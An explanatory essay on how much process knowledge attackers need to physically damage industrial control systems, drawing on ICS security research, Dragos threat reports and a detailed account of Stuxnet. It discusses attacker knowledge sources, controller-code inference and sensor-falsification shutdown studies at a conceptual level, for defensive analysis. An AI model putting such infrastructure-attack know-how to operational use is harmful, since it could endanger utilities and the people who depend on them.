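# Process comprehension as the bottleneck for physically damaging cyberattacks

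## What does an attacker have to know to damage a plant?

Industrial control systems are the sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that run physical processes such as water treatment, oil refining and power generation. Intruders have broken into such systems, but have only occasionally damaged machinery as a result. Many specialists think the main thing attackers lack is process comprehension, an understanding of the physical process and of the parts that keep it running safely. Whether they are right affects how dangerous a stolen password is, and how much an AI model with a good grasp of engineering could add to that danger.

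People have called the exploitation of control systems both easy and impossible. In 2017, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi asked which is true in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*. Part of the answer is that the two descriptions refer to different tasks. Getting into a control system can be easy, but deliberately making the plant do something harmful requires different knowledge.

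### A water tank and its controls

In a town's water system, a pump in the valley fills a tank on a hill, and gravity carries the water to the houses. Demand rises in the morning and falls at night, so something has to keep starting and stopping the pump.

A level sensor measures the height of the water and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that does one job. The controller compares the value with the level the engineers chose and switches the pump on or off. The pump is the actuator, the part that moves something physical. Engineers call this a closed loop because each measurement determines the next command, which in turn changes the next measurement.

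People work with the loop through an operator screen, a historian and an engineering workstation. The operator screen shows a drawing of the tank with its current level and lets the operator switch the pump from automatic to manual control. The historian is a database that stores the readings, so that someone can later find out why the tank ran low. The engineering workstation is the computer where engineers write the controller's program and keep their notes on it.

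The tank's safety system is a separate switch near the rim that cuts power to the pump when water touches it, regardless of the controller's commands. This kind of automatic shutdown is called a trip. The tank also has an overflow pipe, which has no electronics.

*Defending critical infrastructure* (Butrimas, 2022) compares sensors to the five senses because they give the controller its information about the physical world. The controller acts on that information whether or not it is correct. Butrimas cites the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, neither of which was caused by an attack. In each, a bad sensor fed data to a flight control system that could override the pilot.

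An intruder at the tank's operator screen can start a pump with one click. The result depends on things the screen doesn't show: whether the overflow pipe can carry off everything the pump delivers, whether the switch at the rim works, what lies downhill, and how soon somebody drives up to look.

### General knowledge and site knowledge

Green and colleagues coined "process comprehension" for "the understanding of system characteristics and components responsible for the safe delivery of service", including every relevant physical and computational attribute. A damage scenario is a chain of physical events by which the process could harm equipment or people. An attacker with one in mind must know which system it involves, how that system fails, and which of its components or variables matter to that failure.

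An attacker needs two kinds of knowledge to damage a plant. The first, general process knowledge, applies to a type of plant or machine, such as how gravity-fed tanks behave, what a centrifugal pump tolerates, or why engineers put a switch at a tank's rim. Textbooks and training courses cover it, and many engineers know it. Green and colleagues treat it as the starting point, which tells an attacker what information to look for.

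Site knowledge consists of facts about one plant, such as its layout, its limits, its control program and the names its engineers gave to things. A controller uses numbered inputs, outputs and memory locations, and only the site's own names for them (its tags) link a number to a pump. Green and colleagues rank finding these links among the most time-consuming parts of the work. They also argue that this knowledge does not transfer between plants. Two waterworks that do the same job may differ in scale, equipment, age and configuration, so an attacker could reuse the same computer techniques at the second one but would have to learn the process afresh.

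An attacker needs both general engineering knowledge and facts about the particular site. A manufacturer may publish what its pump can withstand, but that figure is no use to an attacker who doesn't know which pump the town bought. Likewise, a stolen drawing of the pumping station means little to somebody who cannot read such drawings.

Green and colleagues (2017) define a targeted attack as one that changes the physical process without authorisation or detection, in contrast to opportunistic disruption such as flooding a network with traffic. The requirement to avoid detection deserves some suspicion because it adds to what the attacker must know. Besides understanding the process, the attacker has to know what the operator normally sees, what the historian records and which other instruments would reveal the change, though Green and colleagues make an exception for an attacker who wants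 an instantaneous effect. An attacker who does not mind setting off alarms can skip most of that. The study's small water testbed therefore shows how much an attacker must learn to do harm undetected, which is more than the minimum for doing harm.

### Two stages of an attack

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) describes when in an attack this knowledge is needed. "Kill chain" is a military term for the sequence of steps that an attack has to complete, and analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin applied it to computer intrusions in 2011. Assante and Lee, who both taught industrial security at the SANS Institute, a training organisation, found that the sequence did not fit industrial targets unchanged, so they kept something close to it as stage 1 and added a stage 2.

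Stage 1 is espionage. The attackers pick and research a target, get in through a phishing email or a stolen login, set up a way to return and look around. They may learn a good deal because, as Assante and Lee warn, companies keep a significant amount of information about their processes and engineering on business networks that connect to the internet. Attackers can sometimes skip this stage if the plant has left its control equipment open to the internet or a supplier has already lost the relevant files.

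Stage 2 has three phases. In the first, the attackers develop and tune a capability for one particular installation and one intended effect. They will most likely do this on their own premises with stolen data, because experimenting on a running plant risks alerting its operators. In the second, they validate the capability by testing it on similar or identical equipment, which they may have to buy. In the third, they deliver and carry out the attack. Months or years can pass between the stages, and the defender can observe almost nothing during that time.

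Assante and Lee put the need for knowledge in stage 2 because the underlying process and its engineers' decisions make each control system different, and an attacker who wants a particular effect has to understand those differences. Denying service to a control system is near the easy end of their difficulty scale. Manipulating the process in a designed way is significantly harder, as is keeping the option to attack again.

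NSA and CISA, the American agencies for signals intelligence and for infrastructure security, warned in September 2022 that states can easily obtain most control equipment and that groups with limited means can often buy it from willing vendors or second-hand resellers. An attacker can therefore buy the town's model of controller to rehearse on, which makes a mock-up cheaper. But the attacker still has to reconstruct the tank, the hill and the condition of the switch at the rim from site knowledge, or rehearse without them.

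The model also distinguishes two campaigns that look alike from outside. Havex, a malware campaign that collected data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, completed stage 1, and Assante and Lee knew of no documented move to stage 2. Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed uranium centrifuges in Iran, completed both stages. Assante and Lee remark that espionage is in many cases worth more to an attacker than destruction, so Havex's operators may not have wanted to cause damage, and the lack of a known stage 2 attack is not evidence that they were unable to carry one out.

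### Four outcomes

"Damage" covers too much to be useful without a scale. Four outcomes, in rising order, are enough for most purposes.

| Outcome | What happens | At the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | The process keeps running while staff lose time, a display or a password | The operator cannot see the level and drives up to read it |
| Interrupted service | The process stops or its product is unusable, but the equipment survives | The pump stands still and taps run dry until someone restarts it |
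| Damaged equipment | Something needs repair or replacement | The pump's motor or the tank wall fails |
| Harm to people | Someone suffers injury, illness or death | Water floods a house below, or unsafe water reaches the town |

Official documents already use parts of this scale. *Defending OT Operations Against Ongoing Pro-Russia Hacktivist Activity*, a May 2024 fact sheet from CISA and its partners, describes "nuisance effects" and adds that the same groups could pose physical threats to insecure and badly configured sites. NIST's 2023 guide distinguishes equipment protection, where interference endangers costly machinery, from safety systems, where interference endangers lives. This distinction matches the upper half of the table.

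The safety systems that make a plant hard to damage can also make it easy to stop, because they often respond to a problem by shutting the plant down, which is called a trip. Butrimas mentions a nuclear power station where well-meaning staff applied an office-style security policy to a computer and triggered an emergency shutdown of the reactor. They didn't need to understand the reactor to stop it. NSA and CISA point out that such limited effects may be all an attacker wants.

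*Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues, 2015) sorts attacks on chemical plants differently, into equipment damage, production damage and compliance violation. The last two hurt a company without breaking its machines. On the four-step scale, a ruined batch counts as interrupted service, and a breach of an emissions permit is ranked by its physical effect. The scale ranks only direct effects, so an assessment that stops at "interrupted service" would miss the deaths that a long power cut in winter can cause.

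### Three claims and one product

When people call process comprehension the bottleneck, they may mean any of three things:

- The necessity claim: without comprehension, an attacker cannot cause damage.
- The usual-obstacle claim: lack of comprehension is what most often stops attackers who already have access.
- The odds claim: comprehension raises the chance of damage and its severity, and attackers without it sometimes succeed anyway.

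Attackers do not always need to understand a process to cause physical damage. CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a joint advisory with the FBI, the NSA and agencies from other countries, describes groups that have caused some damage even though they frequently misunderstand the processes they tamper with and cannot predict what their changes will do. They have not injured anyone so far, and the most common effect was a temporary loss of the operator's view. Assante and Lee come closest to claiming that process knowledge is necessary, writing that attacks with significant physical effect "require adversaries to become intimately aware of the process being automated". Butrimas likewise holds that attacking an operation protected by layers of engineering and safety systems takes advanced knowledge.

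Someone who holds that attackers must understand the process to cause damage can reasonably narrow the claim to severe damage, reliable damage, or damage at a well-protected plant. Assante and Lee's wording allows this, since they write of "reliable or predictable" destruction. But the narrower claim does not show that a plant is safe from people who do not understand it.

To test whether poor process comprehension is the usual obstacle, one would have to count the attackers who had access, wanted to cause damage and tried, and then find out why each of them stopped. Nobody publishes that count. The attackers behind Havex had access but may not have wanted to cause damage, so they may not belong in it.

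The odds claim is the easiest to defend, but it is the least informative without an estimate of how much comprehension raises the chance of damage. Even a doubling would be worth knowing about. If comprehension raised the chance a hundredfold, the odds claim would be nearly the same in practice as the necessity claim.

A simple product shows where all three apply:

P(damage) = P(access) × P(control | access) × P(damage | control)

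Damage here means the upper two outcomes in the table. Access means the attacker can reach the control system, and control means the attacker can issue commands that the equipment carries out. The vertical bar means "given". The product is exact as long as damage happens only through control and control only through access, which holds for deliberate attacks. It leaves out accidents, which do occur. Assante and Lee note that just scanning an industrial network can upset the equipment on it.

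The bottleneck claim concerns the last factor. Krotofil and Larsen (2015), in *What You Always Wanted and Now Can*, made the same point in words when they argued that damage stays limited if the attacker cannot turn control of the system into the intended physical outcome. The factor itself splits according to what the attacker understands. Let q be the share of attackers with control who comprehend the process, let a be the chance of damage for them, and let b be the chance for everyone else. Then

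P(damage | control) = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Under the necessity claim, b is zero. Under the odds claim, b is above zero but smaller than a. Under the usual-obstacle claim, q is small, a is much larger than b, and more attackers drop out at this step than between access and control.

The difference a − b is how much an attacker without comprehension gains by acquiring it, whether from a retired plant engineer, manuals or a language model. Other factors limit this gain. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a one in ten chance of reaching usable control, and that the chance of then causing damage is 1 per cent without comprehension (b) and 20 per cent with it (a). Full comprehension raises the overall chance of damage twentyfold, from one in a thousand to one in fifty. Even if comprehension guaranteed damage once the attacker had control, the overall chance would be only one in ten.

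The product is meaningful only if all three factors describe the same attacker and the same plant. Multiplying an access rate from unprotected farm equipment by a damage rate from refineries gives a figure that applies to no real attacker or plant. The last two factors also overlap. An attacker who reaches a bare controller needs site knowledge just to tell which output drives the pump, so lacking that knowledge already lowers the chance of success at the control step. An operator screen removes that part of the problem because the plant's engineers have labelled everything on it.

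## Why does access to the controls not bring that knowledge?

An intruder at a labelled operator screen no longer has to work out which output drives which pump, but still faces two obstacles to causing a planned physical effect. First, the facts about a plant are spread across a controller program, a screen, a database and a set of drawings, each made for a different job. Second, the process reacts to any change. Control loops correct it, operators respond to alarms, and trips shut equipment down, so a command that the equipment obeys may have an effect the intruder never intended.

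### A tank with an alarm and a trip

A storage tank holds 10 cubic metres and is 60 per cent full. Its outlet is closed, and liquid keeps coming in at 0.5 cubic metres a minute. After t minutes the tank holds

V(t) = 6 + 0.5t cubic metres

so the level rises by 5 percentage points a minute. The plant's engineers have put an alarm at 80 per cent and a trip at 90 per cent. The alarm sounds after 4 minutes. If nobody responds, the trip acts after 6 minutes and stops the inflow with 1 cubic metre of space left. Even if the inlet valve took half a minute to close, at least 0.75 cubic metres would stay empty. The result is a shutdown. The plant loses production and somebody has to find out what happened, but nothing breaks.

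An operator may intervene before the trip activates. Suppose she reopens the outlet when the alarm sounds, and the outlet carries 0.8 cubic metres a minute. The tank then loses a net 0.3 cubic metres a minute and returns to 60 per cent in under seven minutes, leaving only an alarm in the log.

An intruder who closes that outlet has control of it, but the chance of causing damage this way is close to zero as long as the trip works.

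The equation is general process knowledge, and any engineer could write it down. The numbers in it are site knowledge. An outsider, even one looking at the operator screen, would probably not know:

- which tag belongs to this tank, and whether its value is a percentage, a height or an unscaled signal
- how much the tank holds and how fast liquid is coming in, which together decide whether it fills in eight minutes or in a day
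- the levels at which the alarm sounds and the trip acts
- what the trip stops, which could be one valve or a whole production line
- whether the tank has an overflow pipe, and where the pipe drains
- what the liquid is, and what it would do to the floor or to a person standing nearby
- who is on duty, and what they do when the alarm sounds
- whether anybody has changed any of this since an engineer last updated the drawings

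A good engineer can guess some of these. Tanks of this kind usually have a high-level alarm set somewhere below the trip. But a guess can be far off. If the real inflow were a tenth of the assumed one, the alarm would sound after 40 minutes instead of 4, and someone who had planned around the shorter time would conclude that nothing was happening.

### Where the answers are kept

Green and colleagues looked for such answers in their 2017 testbed, which moved water between tanks. They kept it small because the detail of a full-size plant is overwhelming, but they chose equipment that real utilities use. A Siemens controller and touch panel ran the process locally. A Schneider telemetry unit reported to a Schneider master station, which stood in for a distant control room, and a Kepware historian stored the readings. The damage scenario was an overflowing tank. Although they call this scenario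 simple, they found that it required significant process comprehension.

| Source | What it revealed | What it hid or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Controller program | The core design of the process, its sensors and actuators, and the safety functions inside the controller | The purpose of each line, if the copy has no comments |
| Operator screen | A picture of the process, what staff can see and change, and how raw signals become units | Most of the underlying detail, if the intruder has only the compiled version |
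| Historian | Readable names for data points, and which values matter to managers | Much of the detail on the operator screen |
| Network traffic | Which devices exchange which values, how often, and the live numbers | What each number stands for |
| Engineering drawings | The complete design, with the type and size of the equipment | Live values |
| Manuals and procedures | What a component tolerates, and how staff run and inspect the plant | How this plant's engineers configured it |

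The same controller program can be readable or nearly useless depending on which computer it comes from. Engineers write it on a workstation, where they can give each line a title and a description. Green and colleagues show one such line that clearly concerns a particular valve. They also show logic taken straight from the controller, without titles, comments or names, which they judged extremely difficult to analyse without further information.

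Some facts about the process are not recorded in the electronics. The testbed has check valves, for example, which let water through in only one direction. They appear on the piping drawing, but an intruder who had read every line of the controller's program could easily have missed them, and would then have planned for a flow that the valves block.

Fragments become more useful in combination. An intruder can use a drawing that names the valves to interpret a program that has only addresses, and a historian's list of names to interpret a stream of unlabelled numbers. Green and colleagues also note that many of these files sit on ordinary workstations and backup servers, where an intruder can take them with ordinary hacking tools. Stealing the files therefore needs no industrial skill, but the intruder must still know which ones matter, match them to each other and understand what they describe.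 In some plants, part of the matching is already done. OPC, a standard for exchanging data between different vendors' products, gives legitimate access to control equipment without anyone having to reconstruct which address belongs to which name, so the study singles out OPC services for protection.

They find it hard to believe that a hacktivist or a "script kiddie" (an amateur who runs other people's tools) could manipulate a process in a targeted way and stay hidden using only public tools. Without detailed knowledge, they write, such a person is unlikely to achieve more than "obvious, noticeable, immediately detectable disruption".

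This is the judgement of people who built the plant and already knew it. They did not ask outsiders to attempt the same thing or measure how long it would take them, so the study shows how much there is to learn but offers little evidence of how many people would fail to learn it. An "immediately detectable" attack can still cause harm, such as a spill, so CISA's account of hacktivists who caused some damage while misreading the process is consistent with the study.

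### What no document contains

Alongside their classification of attacks, Krotofil and colleagues, including Jason Larsen, worked through an attack on a larger simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints, adhesives and coatings. The plant has ten basic process units, including a reactor, a compressor and a distillation column. An operator can read 43 measurements and adjust 26 variables, but the simulation tracks 246 quantities that describe the plant's internal state. The imagined attacker wanted the factory to lose money for a long time without anyone suspecting sabotage.

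The chemistry was easy to get because the open literature covers both the reactions for making vinyl acetate and how factories usually carry them out. The model's builders took their reaction and equipment data from published sources to avoid exposing any company's plant. Their model represents a typical vinyl acetate factory, so someone who studied it thoroughly would have excellent general process knowledge but no knowledge of any particular site.

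Krotofil and colleagues say that reconstructing a particular plant is the most difficult and time-consuming stage of an attack. They write that ten chemical engineers asked to build a talcum powder plant may build ten very different ones, since even a different pump can change the pipes, the tanks and how the plant is controlled.

Documents help an attacker only while they match the plant. In the vinyl acetate model, the team found that one control loop regulated the pressure in a different unit from the one documented. Anyone who trusted the documents would have expected a change to affect one section of the factory, when it would have affected two. This was an academic model with only a handful of papers behind it. Teams repair and alter real chemical plants all year round, so there is no reason to expect their documentation to be more accurate.

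Some facts are not recorded because nobody measures them. The model has no chemical analyser at the reactor's exit, so an intruder could copy every file and read every message on the network without finding out how much vinyl acetate leaves the reactor. The model leaves the analyser out because such analysers are expensive, and a company needs a good reason, such as safety or a significant gain in quality, to install one. Control theory treats this as a problem of observability, meaning whether one can work out a system's internal state from its inputs and outputs. Operators manage with incomplete measurements because they know the plant and mostly want to keep it in its current state. An intruder who wants to move it to a different state has the same measurements and less experience.

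An intruder would also have to learn how the process responds over time. Most physical processes are non-linear, so the response is not proportional to the change that causes it. A vessel may react differently to a second ten degrees of heating than it did to the first. Engineers tune a controller for its expected operating range and may never have tested it outside that range, so even the plant's own staff might not know what it would do there.

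Control loops also disturb each other. Factories save energy by using heat from one unit to warm another, and save material by sending whatever has not reacted back to the start. A change in one place can therefore travel around the plant and return. Krotofil and colleagues warn that without the exact configuration, one cannot always tell whether a response is a fundamental property of the plant or a result of the particular disturbance.

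Some of this knowledge is available only from the running plant. They argue that no diagram is detailed enough to predict precisely how long a disturbance takes to travel down a pipe. An attacker who needs that figure has to get it from the live process, which they regard as a great chance for defenders to notice the attacker.

According to the paper, blindly trying to destroy a process by overheating a tank, without doing all this first, "will probably only result in exercising the emergency shutdown logic" and the relief valves, which open mechanically when the pressure gets too high. This is an expert's expectation about well-protected plants and is not based on a count of attempts.

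Knowing how to run a plant is also different from knowing how it breaks. Krotofil and colleagues describe a group of engineers who were asked to attack a cookie factory and all proposed variations on adding too much salt. The real damage at a food factory came from clogged pipes, which staff had to replace after water pressure and chemicals failed to clear them. Engineers are trained to make a good product, so the first harm they think of is spoiling it. An attacker who recruited a process engineer would gain a lot of general knowledge, but perhaps not the knowledge that matters most for causing damage.

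### Getting by with less

Both studies describe a demanding attack and assume that the attacker wants to stay hidden. Two later papers examined how much of the knowledge an attacker could do without.

In *PCaaD* ("process comprehension at a distance"), Green, Knowles and colleagues (2021) tried to understand a process from its controllers alone, which academics and practitioners had generally thought impractical to do unnoticed. Their approach relies on the ready-made blocks of program code that vendors supply for common jobs such as counting, communicating or regulating a value. A given block is built the same way in a waterworks as in a power station, so someone who recognises it knows what kind of job that part of the controller does and what its stored values are for.

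The team demonstrated this on the Siemens 300 series, a widely used family of controllers, and then on the ET200S, the model that ran the 2017 testbed. Initial experiments suggested that the basic idea also works on other vendors' equipment, but the approach works only partly on newer Siemens controllers. This proof of concept shows that the approach can succeed, but not how often it would succeed in working plants.

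The technique recovers less than its name suggests. Applied to the tank, it might reveal a regulating block with a measured value of 60, but not that the 60 is a liquid level, that the tank holds 10 cubic metres, or that there is an overflow pipe. It recognises blocks from a vendor's library, but it cannot recognise code that a plant's own engineers wrote unless the attacker has already obtained that code elsewhere. According to the paper, the result is not full process comprehension, and the technique should be used in addition to the other sources.

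Still, it weakens the idea that an intruder must learn every plant from scratch. The paper cites a study of two car assembly plants whose controllers repeatedly used the same library components. The more a company standardises, the more of what an intruder learns about one controller applies to the next. Siemens replied that the way its older controllers stored data was a design decision from the 1990s, which it could not easily change without breaking existing installations. It advised customers to restrict network access and pointed to improvements in its newer models.

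In *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022), Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues more directly challenge the view that a successful attack requires detailed knowledge of the system, which they say most research argues or assumes. Their attacker has one abstract diagram of the control loops, which shows that a certain sensor feeds a certain control function but not whether the sensor measures pressure or temperature. The attacker has no simulator to practice on, can falsify one sensor once, and wants the plant to shut down quickly.

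The test plant was the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical factory that researchers have used since 1993. The team took two published control designs for it, one using 16 sensors and the other 10, and ran 748 simulations under up to 14 operating conditions, about two and a half years of simulated time in total. An attack counted as a success, or "near-optimal", if it used one of the three sensors that led to the fastest shutdown. For comparison, they calculated the odds of success from picking a sensor at random. They tested three variants of the false reading.

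| Control design | Variant of the test | Success with the diagram | Success at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 sensors | All three | 100% | 19% |
| 10 sensors | Two of the three | 67% | 30% |
| 10 sensors | The remaining one | 33% | 30% |

For the first design, the diagram was enough to find one of the best targets every time. An earlier study with a full simulation of that design also placed the same sensor among the best. For the second design, the diagram's benefit ranged from doubling the odds to almost nothing. Two designs are a weak basis for generalising, particularly when they control the same factory and give such different results.

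But if any shutdown will do, an attacker who understood nothing about the process could usually have shut down the simulated plants by choosing a sensor at random. In the variant that assumes the least knowledge, with no other disturbance, attacks on 15 of the 16 sensors in the first design (94 per cent) and 7 of the 10 in the second (70 per cent) shut the plant down within the 72-hour simulation. The diagram mostly made the shutdown faster. In the first design, a successful random choice took 2.7 hours on average and the informed choice about 11 minutes. In the second, the averages were about 1.6 hours and half an hour.

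Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues conclude that preparing attacks on control systems is easier than people thought. Their simulations support this for shutdowns, where the simulated plant stops itself because it has left its permitted range. In the tank example, this is the trip at 90 per cent. They count an emergency shutdown as process damage, and a company that loses a day's output may well agree, but on the four-step scale it is interrupted service. The simulations do not show whether a vessel would burst or a person would be harmed. They also assume that the attacker can already falsify any sensor. At a real plant, he would first have to find the signal that corresponds to a point on his diagram, which is the problem of tags again.

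Many plants' piping drawings are publicly available, according to the paper. The team also produced a map of this kind, with 4,771 elements, for more than 20 buildings at the University of Twente just by listening to network traffic for seven weeks. The map covered building services, whose communication protocol describes its own control loops, so the result does not carry over directly to a refinery. It does suggest that the difficulty of getting this knowledge depends on the protocol's design and has little to do with how complicated the process is.

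### What intruders now collect

Attackers value process comprehension enough to spend months gathering it. Dragos, an American company that sells security monitoring for industrial networks, tracks groups that break into them. Its *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) reports that in 2025 intruders went beyond holding access in reserve and began mapping control loops. OT, or "operational technology", is the industry's term for control systems and the equipment around them.

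*Launched* (2026), Dragos' summary of the report, describes how a group the company calls KAMACITE surveyed industrial devices in the United States from March to July 2025. The group targeted operator screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways together, the parts needed to follow a command from the screen to the machine and back. Another group, AZURITE, targets engineering workstations and takes alarm data and configuration files. VOLTZITE took the same kinds of data, and Dragos saw it investigating which conditions would make a process stop. For this, Dragos moved VOLTZITE up to stage 2 of Assante and Lee's model, according to its press release on Business Wire.

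These files closely match the 2017 list of sources. An engineering workstation holds the commented version of the controller's program, the version a stranger can read. Alarm data would supply the 80 per cent figure in the tank example.

Collecting configuration files is a step towards comprehension, but someone still has to match them, understand them and fill in what they omit, and the vinyl acetate work suggests that some of what they omit can be learned only from the running plant. Dragos therefore goes too far when it describes the change as removing "the last practical barrier between having access and being able to cause physical consequences", a passage quoted in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Dragos also infers the groups' intentions from their behaviour, and it sells the product that would detect them. A safer reading is that several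 capable groups act as if they lack this knowledge and want it. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* similarly describes a shift from taking inventory to "genuine process comprehension".

SANS Institute also points to a contrary finding, that many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025 never involved controllers. Attackers hit the ordinary servers and login systems on which operators depend, and the plants either could no longer monitor their processes or stopped. VOLTZITE's interest in what makes a process stop is ambiguous for a related reason. The group may be planning a shutdown, for which it needs only the first items on the list of unknowns, or it may want to avoid one, because an early trip would end a more ambitious attack. The files it took would serve either purpose.

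Krotofil and colleagues hoped that an intruder who has to learn from the live process would give himself away. That requires someone to be watching, and Dragos found adequate monitoring of the industrial network in only 46 per cent of its assessments. The organisations assessed had hired a security company, so the figure for industry at large could well be lower. In 30 per cent of the incidents Dragos investigated, the first sign was an operational fault that the owner could not explain.

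## What do Stuxnet and Triton show?

Dragos has watched several groups collect the information needed for an attack. Far fewer have gone on to attack, and the argument that process comprehension is the bottleneck relies on the same few cases. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that sending a command to a controller is easy but learning which command will wreck the machine takes years in an industry, and that most attempts of the past twenty years caused only a nuisance because the attackers lacked that knowledge.

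If process comprehension is the bottleneck, we should find that attackers who broke machines understood them, and that attackers who reached the controls but broke nothing misunderstood the plant. Stuxnet fits the first prediction. Triton and the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the two best-known attacks that did no physical damage, fit the second badly, because bugs in the attackers' software may explain both.

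| Case | Target | Known physical result | Step on the four-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16, from about 2005 | Engineering simulations | None | None |
| Stuxnet, about 2007 to 2010 | Uranium centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, probably but not certainly because of Stuxnet | Damaged equipment |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | A substation serving Kyiv | A short blackout | Interrupted service |
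| Triton, 2017 | Safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant | The plant shut down | Interrupted service |

### What Stuxnet's authors had to know

Natanz enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium hexafluoride gas very fast to separate out the isotope used in reactors and bombs. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link many into a cascade, in which groups of centrifuges called stages pass gas to each other. At the time of Stuxnet, a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The centrifuges were IR-1s, a model based on a European design that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. They broke so often that Iran built a protection system to keep the plant running while staff replaced the failed machines.

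In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-system consultant Ralph Langner (2013) combined an analysis of Stuxnet's code with pictures and other information about the plant. He found two separate attack routines, both meant to crack the centrifuges' spinning rotors. The older one interfered with the protection system to raise the gas pressure inside the machines. The newer one, which most accounts of Stuxnet describe, changed the rotors' speed.

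The older routine required some general process knowledge. Specialists had long known that centrifuge rotors are fragile, and Langner thinks the attackers needed little research to find that out. The routine also required unusual knowledge of the site. Iran's protection system could cut off a vibrating centrifuge while its neighbours kept running, and a second layer relieved the pressure that built up when several machines in one stage were out of use. Langner believes that Pakistan probably never had this second layer. If so, the attackers could not have learned about it from a textbook or from the people who sold Iran the centrifuge design. Their intelligence was detailed enough to cover even the small controllers that monitored the pressure in each stage.

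The attackers also had to find out which tags belonged to which devices. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, analyzes the oldest known version of Stuxnet. That version's code searched the engineers' project files for equipment names and compared them with what the attackers expected at Natanz, including the names of the plant's sections and the number of centrifuges in each stage. When a name matched, the code used it to find the device's controller address. The attackers therefore didn't need a full list of tags in advance, but they had to know the plant well enough to write a test that only Natanz would pass. The code accepted three different numbering schemes, which may mean that the attackers knew the layout of the cascades better than the labels on them.

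The newer routine depended on fewer facts about the plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, recognised two figures in its code, one matching the normal running speed of the IR-1 and the other very close to the speed at which its rotor would fly apart. The code also looked for two makes of the power supplies that set the motors' speed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz regularly, did not know which makes the plant used. Albright and colleagues conclude that if Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's developers had information that the inspectors lacked.

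### How they may have learned it

The public record on how Stuxnet was developed is mostly inference. The February 2011 version of Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* describes a scenario, which it labels as speculation, in which an insider or an early version of the malware stole the design documents and the attackers then built a test environment with the same controllers. Symantec guesses that the work took five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. That can cover only part of the effort, since McDonald and colleagues found traces of the project from as early as November 2005 and a finished sample from November 2007.

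Stuxnet probably reached the plant through other companies. Symantec traced some 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran, and Langner argues that contractors carried the malware into Natanz on laptops and USB sticks. He doubts that the attackers could have got the engineering knowledge they needed from computers alone, and thinks they must have drawn on the people who had earlier sabotaged Iran's programme by supplying it with doctored equipment.

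Iran had broadcast some of the site knowledge on television, though Langner began his research believing that the design of Natanz was top secret. Footage of the control room and of a presidential visit in 2008 showed the operators' screens, and from these he worked out how many stages a cascade had and how many centrifuges were in each. The broadcasts were public, but published research on Natanz, mostly by nuclear scientists, had made no use of them until then. Langner could read an operator screen and already knew from the code what to look for.

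Langner infers from engineering that the attackers tested on real machines. He considers the malware too complex to have had any hope of working untested, and he points out that an empty centrifuge responds quite differently from one that contains gas. He concludes that the attackers must have had a working cascade of IR-1 machines filled with real uranium hexafluoride, which in his judgement puts such an operation beyond criminals and terrorists. No document or witness in his paper confirms that the test cascade existed. The argument is also weaker for the newer routine, which was far simpler than the older one and which, by his own account, offered a good chance of damage without a predictable result, because an attacker who accepts that uncertainty can test less.

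The older routine was complex and brittle. According to Langner, any change to the plant's configuration would have made it useless, and Iran later did change the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade. In 2009 the attackers switched to the simpler method. McDonald and colleagues take the switch as a sign that the early version had not fully met the attackers' goals. Langner leaves open whether the older routine had done nothing, had destroyed more than intended, or was replaced simply because the attackers had a new idea. The breakage that analysts usually attribute to Stuxnet came after the switch. If Stuxnet caused it, the version that needed less site knowledge probably caused most of the damage.

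### Did it slow enrichment?

In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that normal failures could reach 10 per cent a year, or about 870 of the 8,692 machines a year and 220 every three months. If Iran lost the 1,000 within about three months, it lost them at more than four times that rate.

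The main rival explanation for the losses at Natanz is a bad batch of centrifuges, since the losses were concentrated in one section of the plant. Albright and colleagues could not rule this out, but they say it doesn't explain why those machines ran for so long before failing. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the makes of power supply that the code looked for. They call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation and list what remains unknown, including whether the plant's other control systems saved some of the machines.

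Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly in the same months and then held steady, though well below what the centrifuges were designed to produce. The Cato Institute reports that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment for a time. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) calls the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that Stuxnet may even have been of net benefit to Iran. Langner, by contrast, estimates a setback of two years but does not explain how he derived the figure.

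These accounts partly address different questions. The stockpile's growth shows that Stuxnet did not stop the programme, but not how large the stockpile would have been without the attack. The stockpile could also have grown even if a great many rotors broke, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges and some 4,000 in operation. The bottleneck claim depends on whether Stuxnet physically damaged equipment, and the evidence suggests that it did but does not prove it.

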